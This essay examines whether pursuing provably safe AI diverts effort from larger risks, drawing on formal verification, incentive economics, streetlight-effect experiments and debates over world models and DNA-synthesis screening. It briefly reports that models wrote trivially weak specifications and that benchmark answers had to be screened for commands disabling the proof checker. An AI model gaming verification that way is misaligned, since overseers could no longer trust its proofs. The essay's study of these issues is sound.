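# Does the Pursuit of Provable AI Safety Divert Effort from the Largest Risks?

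## What is the streetlight worry about provable safety?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching for something where it is easiest to look instead of where it is most likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because that is where the light is.

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers want mathematical guarantees. Someone writes down exactly what counts as safe, and a computer checks a proof that a system meets that description. Critics fear that this work repeats the mistake of the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They worry that people and money are gathering around problems that can be defined exactly, even though the risks that will decide how AI turns out are hard to define that way.

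O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced the streetlight joke to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where an officer finds a man groping around Copley Square at midnight for a $2 bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The joke had reached the social sciences by 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan complained that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in behavioural science. Kaplan's target was closer to provable safety than the joke suggests. He had trained among the logical positivists, who recast scientific reasoning as a system of formal logic, and he had come to think that the system, however neat, mattered only if it helped explain what working scientists did.

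### A small program and its proof

A simple example, sorting a list of numbers, shows what a proof guarantees. A formal specification is a requirement written in a logic precise enough for a machine to check. A first attempt for a sorting function f might require that, for every list xs, the output f(xs) is in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification on every possible input, because an empty list contains no two neighbours in the wrong order. The proof takes about a line. *Week 9*, a set of course notes for the proof language Lean, points out this trap to students. The usual fix is to also require that f(xs) be a permutation of xs, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each appearing as often as before. The two conditions together fully specify sorting, but the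 second is not enough alone, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

A real sorting program needs a longer proof. Insertion sort takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in an already sorted list. The proof runs by induction. The empty list is in order, and inserting a number into a sorted list keeps it in order and changes its contents only by adding that number. Every finite list can be built from the empty list by adding one number at a time, so the proof covers every list, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test. A proof checker is a program that accepts such a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Formal verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, given stated assumptions.

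The empty-list program also helps separate two things that can go wrong. The specification–implementation gap is the difference between what a system does and what its specification requires. A proof closes this gap, even for the empty-list program, which does exactly what the ordered-output specification requires. The world–specification gap is the difference between the specification and what people need. People who sort a list want their numbers back, but the specification doesn't require that. A proof about the program cannot close this gap because it takes the specification as its starting point.

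Adding the permutation condition narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If a clinic sorts its patients by arrival time when the doctors need them sorted by urgency, the sorting can meet the full textbook definition and still send the wrong patient in first. *Sort*, a textbook chapter on verifying insertion sort, says that nobody can prove a specification is the right one, because the real requirement is an informal idea in someone's mind. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." We can still build confidence in a specification indirectly, for example by writing the requirement twice in different terms and proving the two versions equivalent. The chapter has students do this with two definitions of "sorted", one that compares neighbours and another that compares every pair of positions.

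Language models now write specifications, and some of their failures resemble the empty list example. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn informal problems into formal ones, includes a problem whose answer had to consist of pairs of numbers with no common factor. One model's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter. For a lower-case letter, a model's specification required only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. The verification tool accepted this specification, as well as one that read "ensures true", a condition that every program meets.

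Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give a rough idea of how common the problem is. They asked models to write programs together with proofs from thousands of given specifications, then inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The models had not cheated in these cases, because a trivial answer is correct when the specification allows it.

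That makes the specification part of what engineers call the trusted base, everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything. The trusted base also includes the assumptions, the proof checker and the hardware. The checker is often the least worrying part, because it can be tiny. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes one that is 350 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read. Bursuc and colleagues still had to screen the models' answers for commands that switch the checker off, and to stop models from replacing the specification with a trivial one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

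### From sorted lists to powerful AI

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets out the best-known plan for extending this kind of proof to advanced AI. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its first author, David Dalrymple, was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI or one of its outputs satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The AI itself may remain a black box, as long as nothing it produces takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

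Sorting needed no world model because its correctness depends only on the input and output, whereas whether an output is harmful depends on what happens afterwards. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before anyone synthesises them. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin. Applying it requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and the system has to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a deliberately cautious limit. The proof would not reveal an error in the model's biology.

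Dalrymple and colleagues describe two main ways of handling imperfect models. The first is sound overapproximation, in which the model includes every behaviour that can occur in reality and may include others that can't. A model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian step in any direction at any speed a human can reach. A car that is provably safe under all those possibilities is safe around the real pedestrian, although it may have to drive very slowly. The second is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy with a flawless proof should then satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, possible errors in the model alone lower that guaranteed minimum to about 37%.

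The plan allows a wide range of specifications, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A level 7 specification encodes everything humans might want, in every context. Much of the streetlight worry concerns the gap between those two levels.

Proponents of provable safety differ on how necessary it is. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in safety-critical AI, but they want a portfolio that includes testing, and they concede that their architecture "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), published a year earlier, goes further. Its subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or surpass people in all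 areas).

Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AGI may find that way, and a malicious one, or one in malicious hands, will use it. They also consider safety based on evidence or belief inadequate, because a clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate belief. They conclude that humanity needs a technological base for which safety proofs exist. In the future they describe, AI writes the code and the proof, humans keep control of the specification (with AI assistance), and AI never writes the proof checker.

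They also recommend starting with "easier and very well-specified challenges" before tackling a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct. Their examples include computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials, secure blockchains and protected privacy. A critic could cite this advice as support for the streetlight worry, but a defender could reply that they also ask for early work to focus on parts of systems that carry existential risk, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories.

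Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on AI to make proofs easy to produce soon, and early results were encouraging. Bursuc and colleagues report that the share of programs models could verify on a 782-program benchmark rose from 68% in June 2024 to about 96% a little over a year later, pooling the successes of several models. Interest in proof has also spread beyond the Guaranteed Safe AI circle. Singh and Chawla, in *Position*, call formal methods "the principled foundation of safe AI" and want to apply them directly to trained models, both during and after training.

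### Four premises

Much of the published criticism is about whether such guarantees are feasible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, picks out two critiques as the most substantive, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats will come soon. The streetlight worry is a different complaint. It could be right even if every proof succeeded, just as the drunk may search the lit pavement with great skill. It is a claim about where effort goes, and it rests on four premises:

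1. Demand for guarantees moves effort. When funders, employers or regulators ask for proofs, researchers and money follow.
2. The effort moves toward what is easy to specify, and tends to stay there.
3. The decisive risks are elsewhere, among problems that nobody knows how to write as a specification.
4. The effort would otherwise have gone to those risks.

The joke makes these claims look like one because it takes the hardest of them for granted, since the drunk already knows that his keys are in the park. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) separates two situations that people use the saying for. Someone who knows that the wallet fell in the dark alley wastes time searching under the lamp, but someone who doesn't know where it fell is right to start in the light, as long as they are willing to move on to the alley later. AI safety researchers don't agree on where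 the largest risks are. They hold different threat models (accounts of who or what could cause harm, and how), and a risk that looks decisive under one may look secondary under another.

The joke also leaves out what the man would have done without the lamp. He might have searched the park, or he might have gone home to bed, in which case the lamp did not divert him from the park. Similarly, whether provable safety diverts effort depends on what a specialist in formal verification would work on if nobody were paying for proofs about AI. The answer could well be different for a grant than for a person.

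The premises therefore need different kinds of evidence. Budgets and careers can show whether effort moved and what it moved toward, but they are only indirect evidence of what people would have done instead. Which risks are decisive depends on the threat models. The full charge, that provable safety diverts effort from the largest risks, needs all four premises. If some hold only partly, the loss is correspondingly smaller.

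Defenders of provable safety hold that proof can settle the parts of the problem that people can specify, some of which are serious. They think this frees people to work on the questions that need judgment.

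## How could a demand for guarantees pull effort away from larger risks?

Effort can drift toward problems that are easy to specify even if everyone is sensible and nobody believes those problems matter most. Economists have described two ways this can happen. A person with two duties may neglect the one that brings no reward, and a group of searchers who can see a decent prize may stop looking for a better one. Neither account is about AI, so each applies to AI safety research only to the extent that the research meets its conditions.

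### Rewarding the part that shows

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers bonuses based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever was on the test.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker gives t₁ hours to a task whose results the employer can measure and t₂ hours to a task whose results the employer can't. The employer pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The work costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total hours. Leaving aside a term for the risk of uneven pay, the worker chooses hours to maximise

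αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker α more and takes no more effort. Any bonus, however small, therefore leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured task. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind doing a certain amount of work, so a worker on a fixed wage does that amount and divides it between the tasks as the employer asks.

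An employer who badly needs the unmeasured task may therefore do best to pay nothing extra for the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract in the model has no bonus for punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why homeowners rarely offer such bonuses, although delays can make their lives miserable. Commercial clients often offer them, because they can specify and inspect quality.

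The all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where time spent on either makes the other easier. A bonus for the measured task then increases work on the unmeasured one too. Work on proofs might help other safety work in this way. A researcher who has to write down exactly what a DNA screening system must prevent may see more clearly which threats the specification misses.

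Another remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to someone else, and to reward the first worker more strongly for results. A provable-safety program with strict milestones fits this advice well, as long as somebody else is working on the other risks. But a philanthropist or minister who divides money between the two programs, and has to justify the division by visible results, could then have the same incentive as the teacher with the test-score bonus to favor the measurable work.

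### A decent prize in plain sight

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to testing the streetlight joke. In its model, a group of people choose among projects whose value may be low, medium or high. Everyone chooses once, learns what all the chosen projects were worth, and chooses again. Two people who pick the same project both receive its full value, much as two laboratories can both build on a published finding. Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project has medium value.

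An example from the paper shows how this can hurt. Five people face five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so a person who passes up a known 6 to explore gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round. The 20% chance of finding a 15, and so earning 9 more in the second round, is worth 1.8 on average. Because this expected gain is smaller than the loss, all five take the 6 in both rounds and earn 12 each.

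Exploring would have gained the group much more than it cost. If one person finds a project that pays 15, everybody earns more in the second round, so the expected gain across the five people is 9, against a cost of 2.4. If nobody had known about the project that pays 6, they would have spread out over all five projects, found one that pays 15 about two times in three, and earned an average of 14.6 each.

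Information causes this harm only under certain conditions. If the known project is poor, people avoid it and keep exploring. If it is the best kind, they are right to converge on it. A medium project does harm when it is good enough that people prefer it to exploring alone and the best projects are neither too rare nor too common. If the best projects are very rare, exploring isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if they are common, people will explore anyway.

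Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 180 participants in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond, with values such as 1, 6 and 11. Groups that began with no information found a diamond in every round that contained one. Groups that knew the location of a ruby found a diamond in only 46% of such rounds. These groups explored 45% of the unknown mountains, compared with 83% for the groups without information, and earned about 5% less. Knowing the location of a topaz made no significant difference.

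Groups that knew about the ruby earned about €5 more than the others on the first choice, but about €8 less on the second. A research funder who checked the results right after the first choice would have concluded that the information was helping.

Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, knowing about the ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, less than half the original drop. When only one could profit, knowing about the ruby had no effect on what groups found.

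The same paper has evidence from the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982 researchers found a moderately promising gene for Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and research concentrated on it. They identified the real cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a hereditary condition of the colon, produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause by 1991. Across several thousand diseases, those whose best lead by 2000 was moderately promising were about 11 percentage points less likely to reach a breakthrough than those with only weak leads (16 in the paper's abstract). Diseases with moderately promising leads may simply have been harder, so the economists also used the fact that scientists tend to study genes that humans share with mice first, because it is cheaper, and found an effect in the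 same direction. The effect was not significant in the diseases with the most researchers.

Proof draws effort away from larger risks only if its results are visible and valuable enough to attract people, but worth less than what those people would otherwise achieve. Many defenders of provable safety would dispute the last condition. If computers that nobody can break into would remove one of the largest dangers from AI, then it is good for many people to work on proof.

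Exploring brings even less reward in AI safety research than it did in the Vienna experiment. The players there recognised a diamond as soon as they dug one up, but someone studying whether an AI system's goals will stay the same as it gains power may not know for years whether an idea was any good.

### How a research field could follow the light

A funder might have to decide after two years whether to renew a grant. A group working on verified software can show, as Bursuc and colleagues did, that its models verify a larger share of benchmark programs than before. A group studying how much authority people should hand to AI systems has no such number. If the funder renews grants based on visible progress, the verified-software group receives a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, even if the funder doesn't think of it as one.

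Academic review can also pull effort away from larger risks. Referees who disagree about most of AI safety can still agree that a theorem follows from its assumptions, or use a proof checker to settle the question. They may never agree on an argument about what an AI system would do once it could outwit its overseers. A cautious committee will therefore find the theorem easier to accept, which gives doctoral students who need publications a reason to choose work that produces theorems.

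Researchers can also replace a hard question with an easier one through small steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose a team wants to prove that an AI system won't help anyone cause a catastrophe. Nobody can specify that formally, so the team instead requires that the system never output a DNA sequence from a list of known hazards. Keeping the list complete is difficult, so the team proves only that a filter checks every output against the current list. The theorem is true and useful, but it offers no protection against a terrorist who uses a sequence that isn't on the list.

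Something similar happened in an Australian program that subsidised home insulation in 2009, although no theorems were involved. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) recounts how concerns about "fraud" at first included incompetent installers and poor work. But after officials turned these concerns into an audit scheme, auditors mostly checked paperwork for financial fraud. In the first months they inspected fewer than 1% of installations. Four people died on projects the program funded, all in cases where young installers lacked training and supervision.

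These pressures make a drift toward proof plausible, but they don't show that it has happened in AI safety.

### What a certificate does to vigilance

A demand for guarantees can leave other work undone, and a guarantee can also make people less careful in the work they do. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

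One example is the battery system of the Boeing 787. The safety assessment put the likelihood of a battery cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, within the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours. The calculation assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to its neighbours. The battery's maker had drawn that conclusion from a single documented test, in which engineers drove a nail through a cell. The company that designed the power subsystem used the maker's figures, Boeing used that company's analysis, and the federal aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Each successive reviewer had one more approval to rely on, but all the approvals depended on that single test.

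An AI certificate could give false assurance if its proof were flawless but its world model wrong. Several of the conditions that Rae and Alexander associate with false assurance can also arise when people sell guarantees. People want certainty and closure. They expect the analysis to confirm that the system is safe, and they treat finding a problem as a failure. Over time the aim may shift from safety to compliance. Complicated notation adds to the danger because authors and reviewers can focus so much on getting the format right that they overlook the content.

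But a team can't reinterpret a failed proof as a pass, as it can with an ordinary test. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, pressure tests kept indicating that the well was leaking. The crew attributed the readings to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before, then switched to a different version of the test that they could read as a pass. Rae and Alexander themselves mention that attempting a formal proof may expose ambiguous requirements or bugs in a design. A team under pressure can still weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption until the proof goes through, so the people who review a certificate need to examine the specification and assumptions most closely.

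The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. Rae and Alexander studied four well-documented accidents in hindsight and offer their account of the causes as a set of hypotheses. Their cases can't show how often safety work lowers vigilance, and a formal proof wasn't central to any of them.

### One hundred researcher-years

A small example shows how much harm overspending on proof could do. All its numbers are invented, and it is only an illustration. A funder has 100 researcher-years to divide between two risks. One is easy to specify, and the other depends heavily on judgment. If a risk receives e researcher-years, the expected loss that remains is

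specifiable risk: 20 · exp(−e/20)

judgment-heavy risk: 80 · exp(−e/100).

With no work, the total loss is 100. The judgment-heavy risk is four times as large as the specifiable risk, but work reduces it much more slowly. Twenty researcher-years would remove 63% of the specifiable risk or only 18% of the judgment-heavy risk.

| Years on specifiable risk | Years on judgment-heavy risk | Specifiable loss left | Judgment-heavy loss left | Total loss |
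|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 29.4 | 49.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 80.0 | 80.1 |

Spending 20 years on the specifiable risk is clearly better than spending none. Spending about 48 years gives the same result as spending none, and spending 60 gives a worse one.

The funder can find the best split by comparing how much risk the next researcher-year would remove in each area. That amount is exp(−e/20) for the specifiable risk and 0.8 · exp(−e/100) for the judgment-heavy risk. If the amounts differ, moving some effort to the area where it removes more risk lowers the total. The amounts are equal at about 20 years on the specifiable risk and 80 on the judgment-heavy risk, where another year on either would remove about 0.36. At 60 and 40, another year of proof would remove 0.05, while another year on the judgment-heavy risk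 would remove 0.54.

Under this rule, work on the smaller risk should sometimes come first. The first year of proof removes about 1.0, against 0.8 for the first year of judgment-heavy work, so a funder with only four researcher-years should spend them all on proof. After about four and a half years that advantage is gone, and roughly five of every six additional years should go to the larger risk, even though proof is still easier.

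The man under the streetlight could use the same rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park. A minute's search is certain to find them if they are under the lamp, but has only a 10% chance of finding them if they are in the park. His first minute would therefore succeed 20% of the time under the lamp and 8% of the time in the park, so he should start under the lamp. If he doesn't find the keys in that minute, they must be in the park, so he should search there next.

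Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, deals with such problems, and its early solutions used the same exponential curve as the example. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered that curve fairly realistic for many military searches but less suitable elsewhere. It may fit a young research field badly. On this curve, the first year of work is the most productive, but researchers on a confusing question may achieve almost nothing for years until someone finds a good way to frame it. A funder who compared only the next researcher-year would then never begin, even if a large commitment would produce very valuable results. In such cases it is better to compare whole programs.

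A searcher can also spend time improving the search method. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) models a searcher who divides effort between looking in a set of boxes and making it easier to detect the object in each box. In AI safety, such an improvement might be a way to specify something that nobody can specify today, or an easier way to produce proofs. Either would change the best way to divide effort.

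False assurance would increase the total loss. Suppose the 20 researcher-years of proof work produce a certificate, and the people working on the judgment-heavy risk relax when they see it. If their effort falls by the equivalent of 16 of their 80 researcher-years, the total loss rises back to 49.5, which cancels the entire benefit of the proof work.

### People who can't switch

The example assumes that a researcher-year is equally useful on either risk. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 researchers are specialists in formal verification who would contribute nothing to the judgment-heavy risk. The 60/40 split, which looked wasteful before, is then the best one available, and it diverts no effort from the judgment-heavy risk. If the funder stopped funding the specialists, the total loss would rise from 54.6 to 73.6.

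Suppose instead that a specialist who switches is half as effective as someone already in the field. The funder should then move about 30 of the 60, which lowers the total loss to 50.6. If those who switch are only a tenth as effective, nearly all 60 should stay where they are.

Research on other sciences suggests that getting scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic. Scientists who won these grants moved toward the topic, but the change faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any of the agency's common grants provide. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants,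 which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Hill, Yin and colleagues found a related "pivot penalty" in millions of papers and patents. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards.

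If AI safety is similar, the demand for guarantees will not easily pull established researchers away from other risks, and cancelling proof programs won't turn many verification specialists into good researchers on those risks. Uncommitted money and students who have not chosen a field are much easier to redirect, so a provable-safety program is more likely to divert them than to divert established researchers.

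A demand for guarantees pulls money away from larger risks only if the money would otherwise have gone to them. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay, argues that most AI safety researchers and activists already work on what is easy instead of on what could decide whether humanity survives. If that is right, a funder who gives up on proof may move the money to other easy work.

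## Which AI risks can be written as a specification?

The third premise of the streetlight worry is that the decisive risks are among the problems nobody knows how to specify. Andrew Dickson argued for this in detail in 2024. He claimed that the difficulty starts well before the proof, when someone has to describe the world in formal terms.

Proofs work on systems with complete rules. Programming languages have such rules, but Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't, and a society is even harder to specify. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof about the physical process of landing or the effects of a defective transistor. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson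 cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

Even complete rules would not be enough, because a prediction also requires knowing the starting conditions. Computing a new virus's effect on a person from first principles would require measuring that person in enormous detail. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would estimate those facts from data and make cautious allowances for error.

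Dickson concludes that any guarantee will be about a rough model of the world and will probably cover only a short period. For some threats, it is hard to see what the model should include. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so a developer trying to prove that it would mislead nobody wouldn't know whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

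In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objects on different grounds. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers may not apply to the actual network.

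Nora Ammann, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", largely agrees about weights in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. But Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require a proof about the weights, because its verifier checks what the AI proposes to do.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, which also applies to that design, is that a world model replaces the original problem with that of convincing everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather its makers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what they are afraid of and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen. If a team worries that an AI system will help someone obtain a toxin, a week of threat modelling might reveal that the chemical supplier never checks its customers. The team could miss this even after spending two years on a formal model of the laboratory.

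Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people inspect those beliefs. That is an advantage, but it comes after the threat modelling, because the team has to know about the supplier before it can include it in the model.

### Guarantees from an inexact model

Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose an AI system controls the current in a power cable that becomes dangerous at 50°C. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody knows the cable's exact temperature, but it is somewhere between 20 and 30°C. Nobody can predict demand exactly either, but engineers are sure that the cable never warms by more than 2°C a minute. After t minutes, its temperature is at most

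30 + 2t.

The cable therefore stays below 50°C for the first ten minutes, for any starting temperature in the range and any change in demand. This bound is a sound overapproximation, like assuming that the pedestrian might step in any direction. It requires only a limit on the starting temperature, so Dickson's missing data matter less than they would for an exact prediction.

The limit becomes less useful with every minute, which fits Dickson's expectation that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if a simpler controller is ready to take over. Suppose engineers have proved that a backup controller will keep the cable below 50°C by cutting the current, as long as it takes over at 46°C or lower. They then don't have to prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. Every minute, a checker calculates the highest temperature the cable could be at two minutes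 later. If the cable is at 42°C now, that temperature is 46°C, so the AI stays in charge. If the cable is at 43°C, it is 47°C, so the backup takes over one minute later, when the cable is at 45°C at most.

A runtime monitor also protects the system by comparing measurements with the model's predictions. If the cable warms by 3°C in a minute, the engineers' assumption was wrong, and the monitor hands control to the backup. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the robot's engineers approximated it with three extra springs. They had no proven limit on the error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball stopped behaving like the simulated one.

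A guarantee can still need monitoring, because it may depend on a condition. The cable is guaranteed to stay cool if it never warms by more than 2°C a minute, and the monitor checks that condition. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but overstates the case in saying it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. However, a customer who hears the word "guarantee" may not realise that it is conditional.

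The same comment dismisses the idea that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. For example, a model in which the cable could warm by 30°C a minute would be sound, but it would guarantee nothing beyond the first 40 seconds. Because engineers already know a great deal about cables, Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration on something harder.

The backup controller also needs a safe state to return to, such as a cooler cable. It can't return to one after a virus has started to spread or a voter has heard a lie.

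Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI has other limits. It suits areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is much less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out. A grid operator can't predict when one household will boil a kettle, but if a million households act independently, their total demand varies only a thousandth as much, relative to its average, as one household's. A single official's decision about whether to follow an AI system's advice doesn't average out in this way. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots either, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe to say, so Ammann and Dickson agree about misinformation.

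### The DNA machine

The two sides disagree most sharply about DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a plot in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. They want to require a proof at every stage. The AI would produce only biological designs that were "provably safe for humans", and the synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.

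Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would require quantum chemistry. Dickson adds that a DNA sequence can do harm in more than one way. It might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it into a person's cells with gene-editing tools. Even for viruses, Dickson thinks a precise prediction would require simulating the whole body over several years.

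Ammann replies that Dickson is asking for the wrong thing. Predicting how often a patient will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computation, but proving that a virus can't infect anyone might not. A virus has to enter a cell to multiply, so Ammann would simulate each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether it could let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If a virus has, say, 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that makes 30,000 small simulations. If none of them shows a way in, the virus can't infect people.

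The argument shows that Dickson's whole-body simulation isn't necessary, but it works only if the model includes every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that contained only proteins could miss these viruses. Someone could add the sugars, but they would then have to show that nothing else was missing, which is the difficulty Hatfield-Dodds described.

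The argument also covers only viruses that infect people. Many bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and some toxins also work outside cells. A crop disease could cause a famine without infecting anyone. The gene-editing route that Dickson mentions doesn't depend on a virus's own way into the cell. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for their DNA example also covers toxins, so Ammann's test would prove only part of it.

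It would also block useful work. Some gene therapies rely on viruses that enter human cells, and many drugs bind to the same surface proteins. Ammann proposes developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing to synthesise only those that no antibody can neutralise. Hospitals would make the antibodies as needed, and a monitoring network would look for the flagged sequences in the environment. Ammann says this is beyond current capabilities. People's safety would also depend on how fast hospitals could respond, which a proof about the synthesis machine cannot establish.

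Omohundro, commenting on the same post, defends a more modest proposal. He says that he and Tegmark assumed a body such as a biosafety board would list the approved sequences, and that the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He says they never meant the machine to work out for itself which DNA is safe. The phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests much more than this, but engineers could start building the modest version. Dalrymple and colleagues also list synthesisers that provably can't make "certain pathogens" among the easier early targets.

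A list of approved sequences also stops pathogens too new to be on any list of known hazards, but a biologist with a harmless new idea has to wait for the board. The formal part is easy because checking whether a sequence is on the list requires no knowledge of biology. The board still needs that knowledge to decide which sequences to approve, and it can make mistakes.

Someone also has to make sure the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Dickson doubts a buyer could ever check this, because it might mean inspecting every transistor. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but concedes that people would also need to trust the hardware.

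Dickson is right that nobody can specify "harmless DNA". But people can specify a rule that would stop many dangerous orders, if they are willing to delay some good research.

### Proofs that exist and proofs that people can find

The main argument for provable safety, according to Omohundro, is that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He thinks critics reverse this argument when they take its supporters to be saying that formal methods make safety easy.

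Even if Omohundro is right, we may not be able to write the specification. The theorem by Gödel that he and Tegmark rely on applies to statements in a formal language. "No one can log in without a valid password" can be turned into such a statement. As far as anyone knows, "This AI doesn't manipulate people" can't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a proof of it exists. Omohundro's argument is a good reason to want proofs where specifications exist, but it doesn't answer Dickson about risks that can't be specified.

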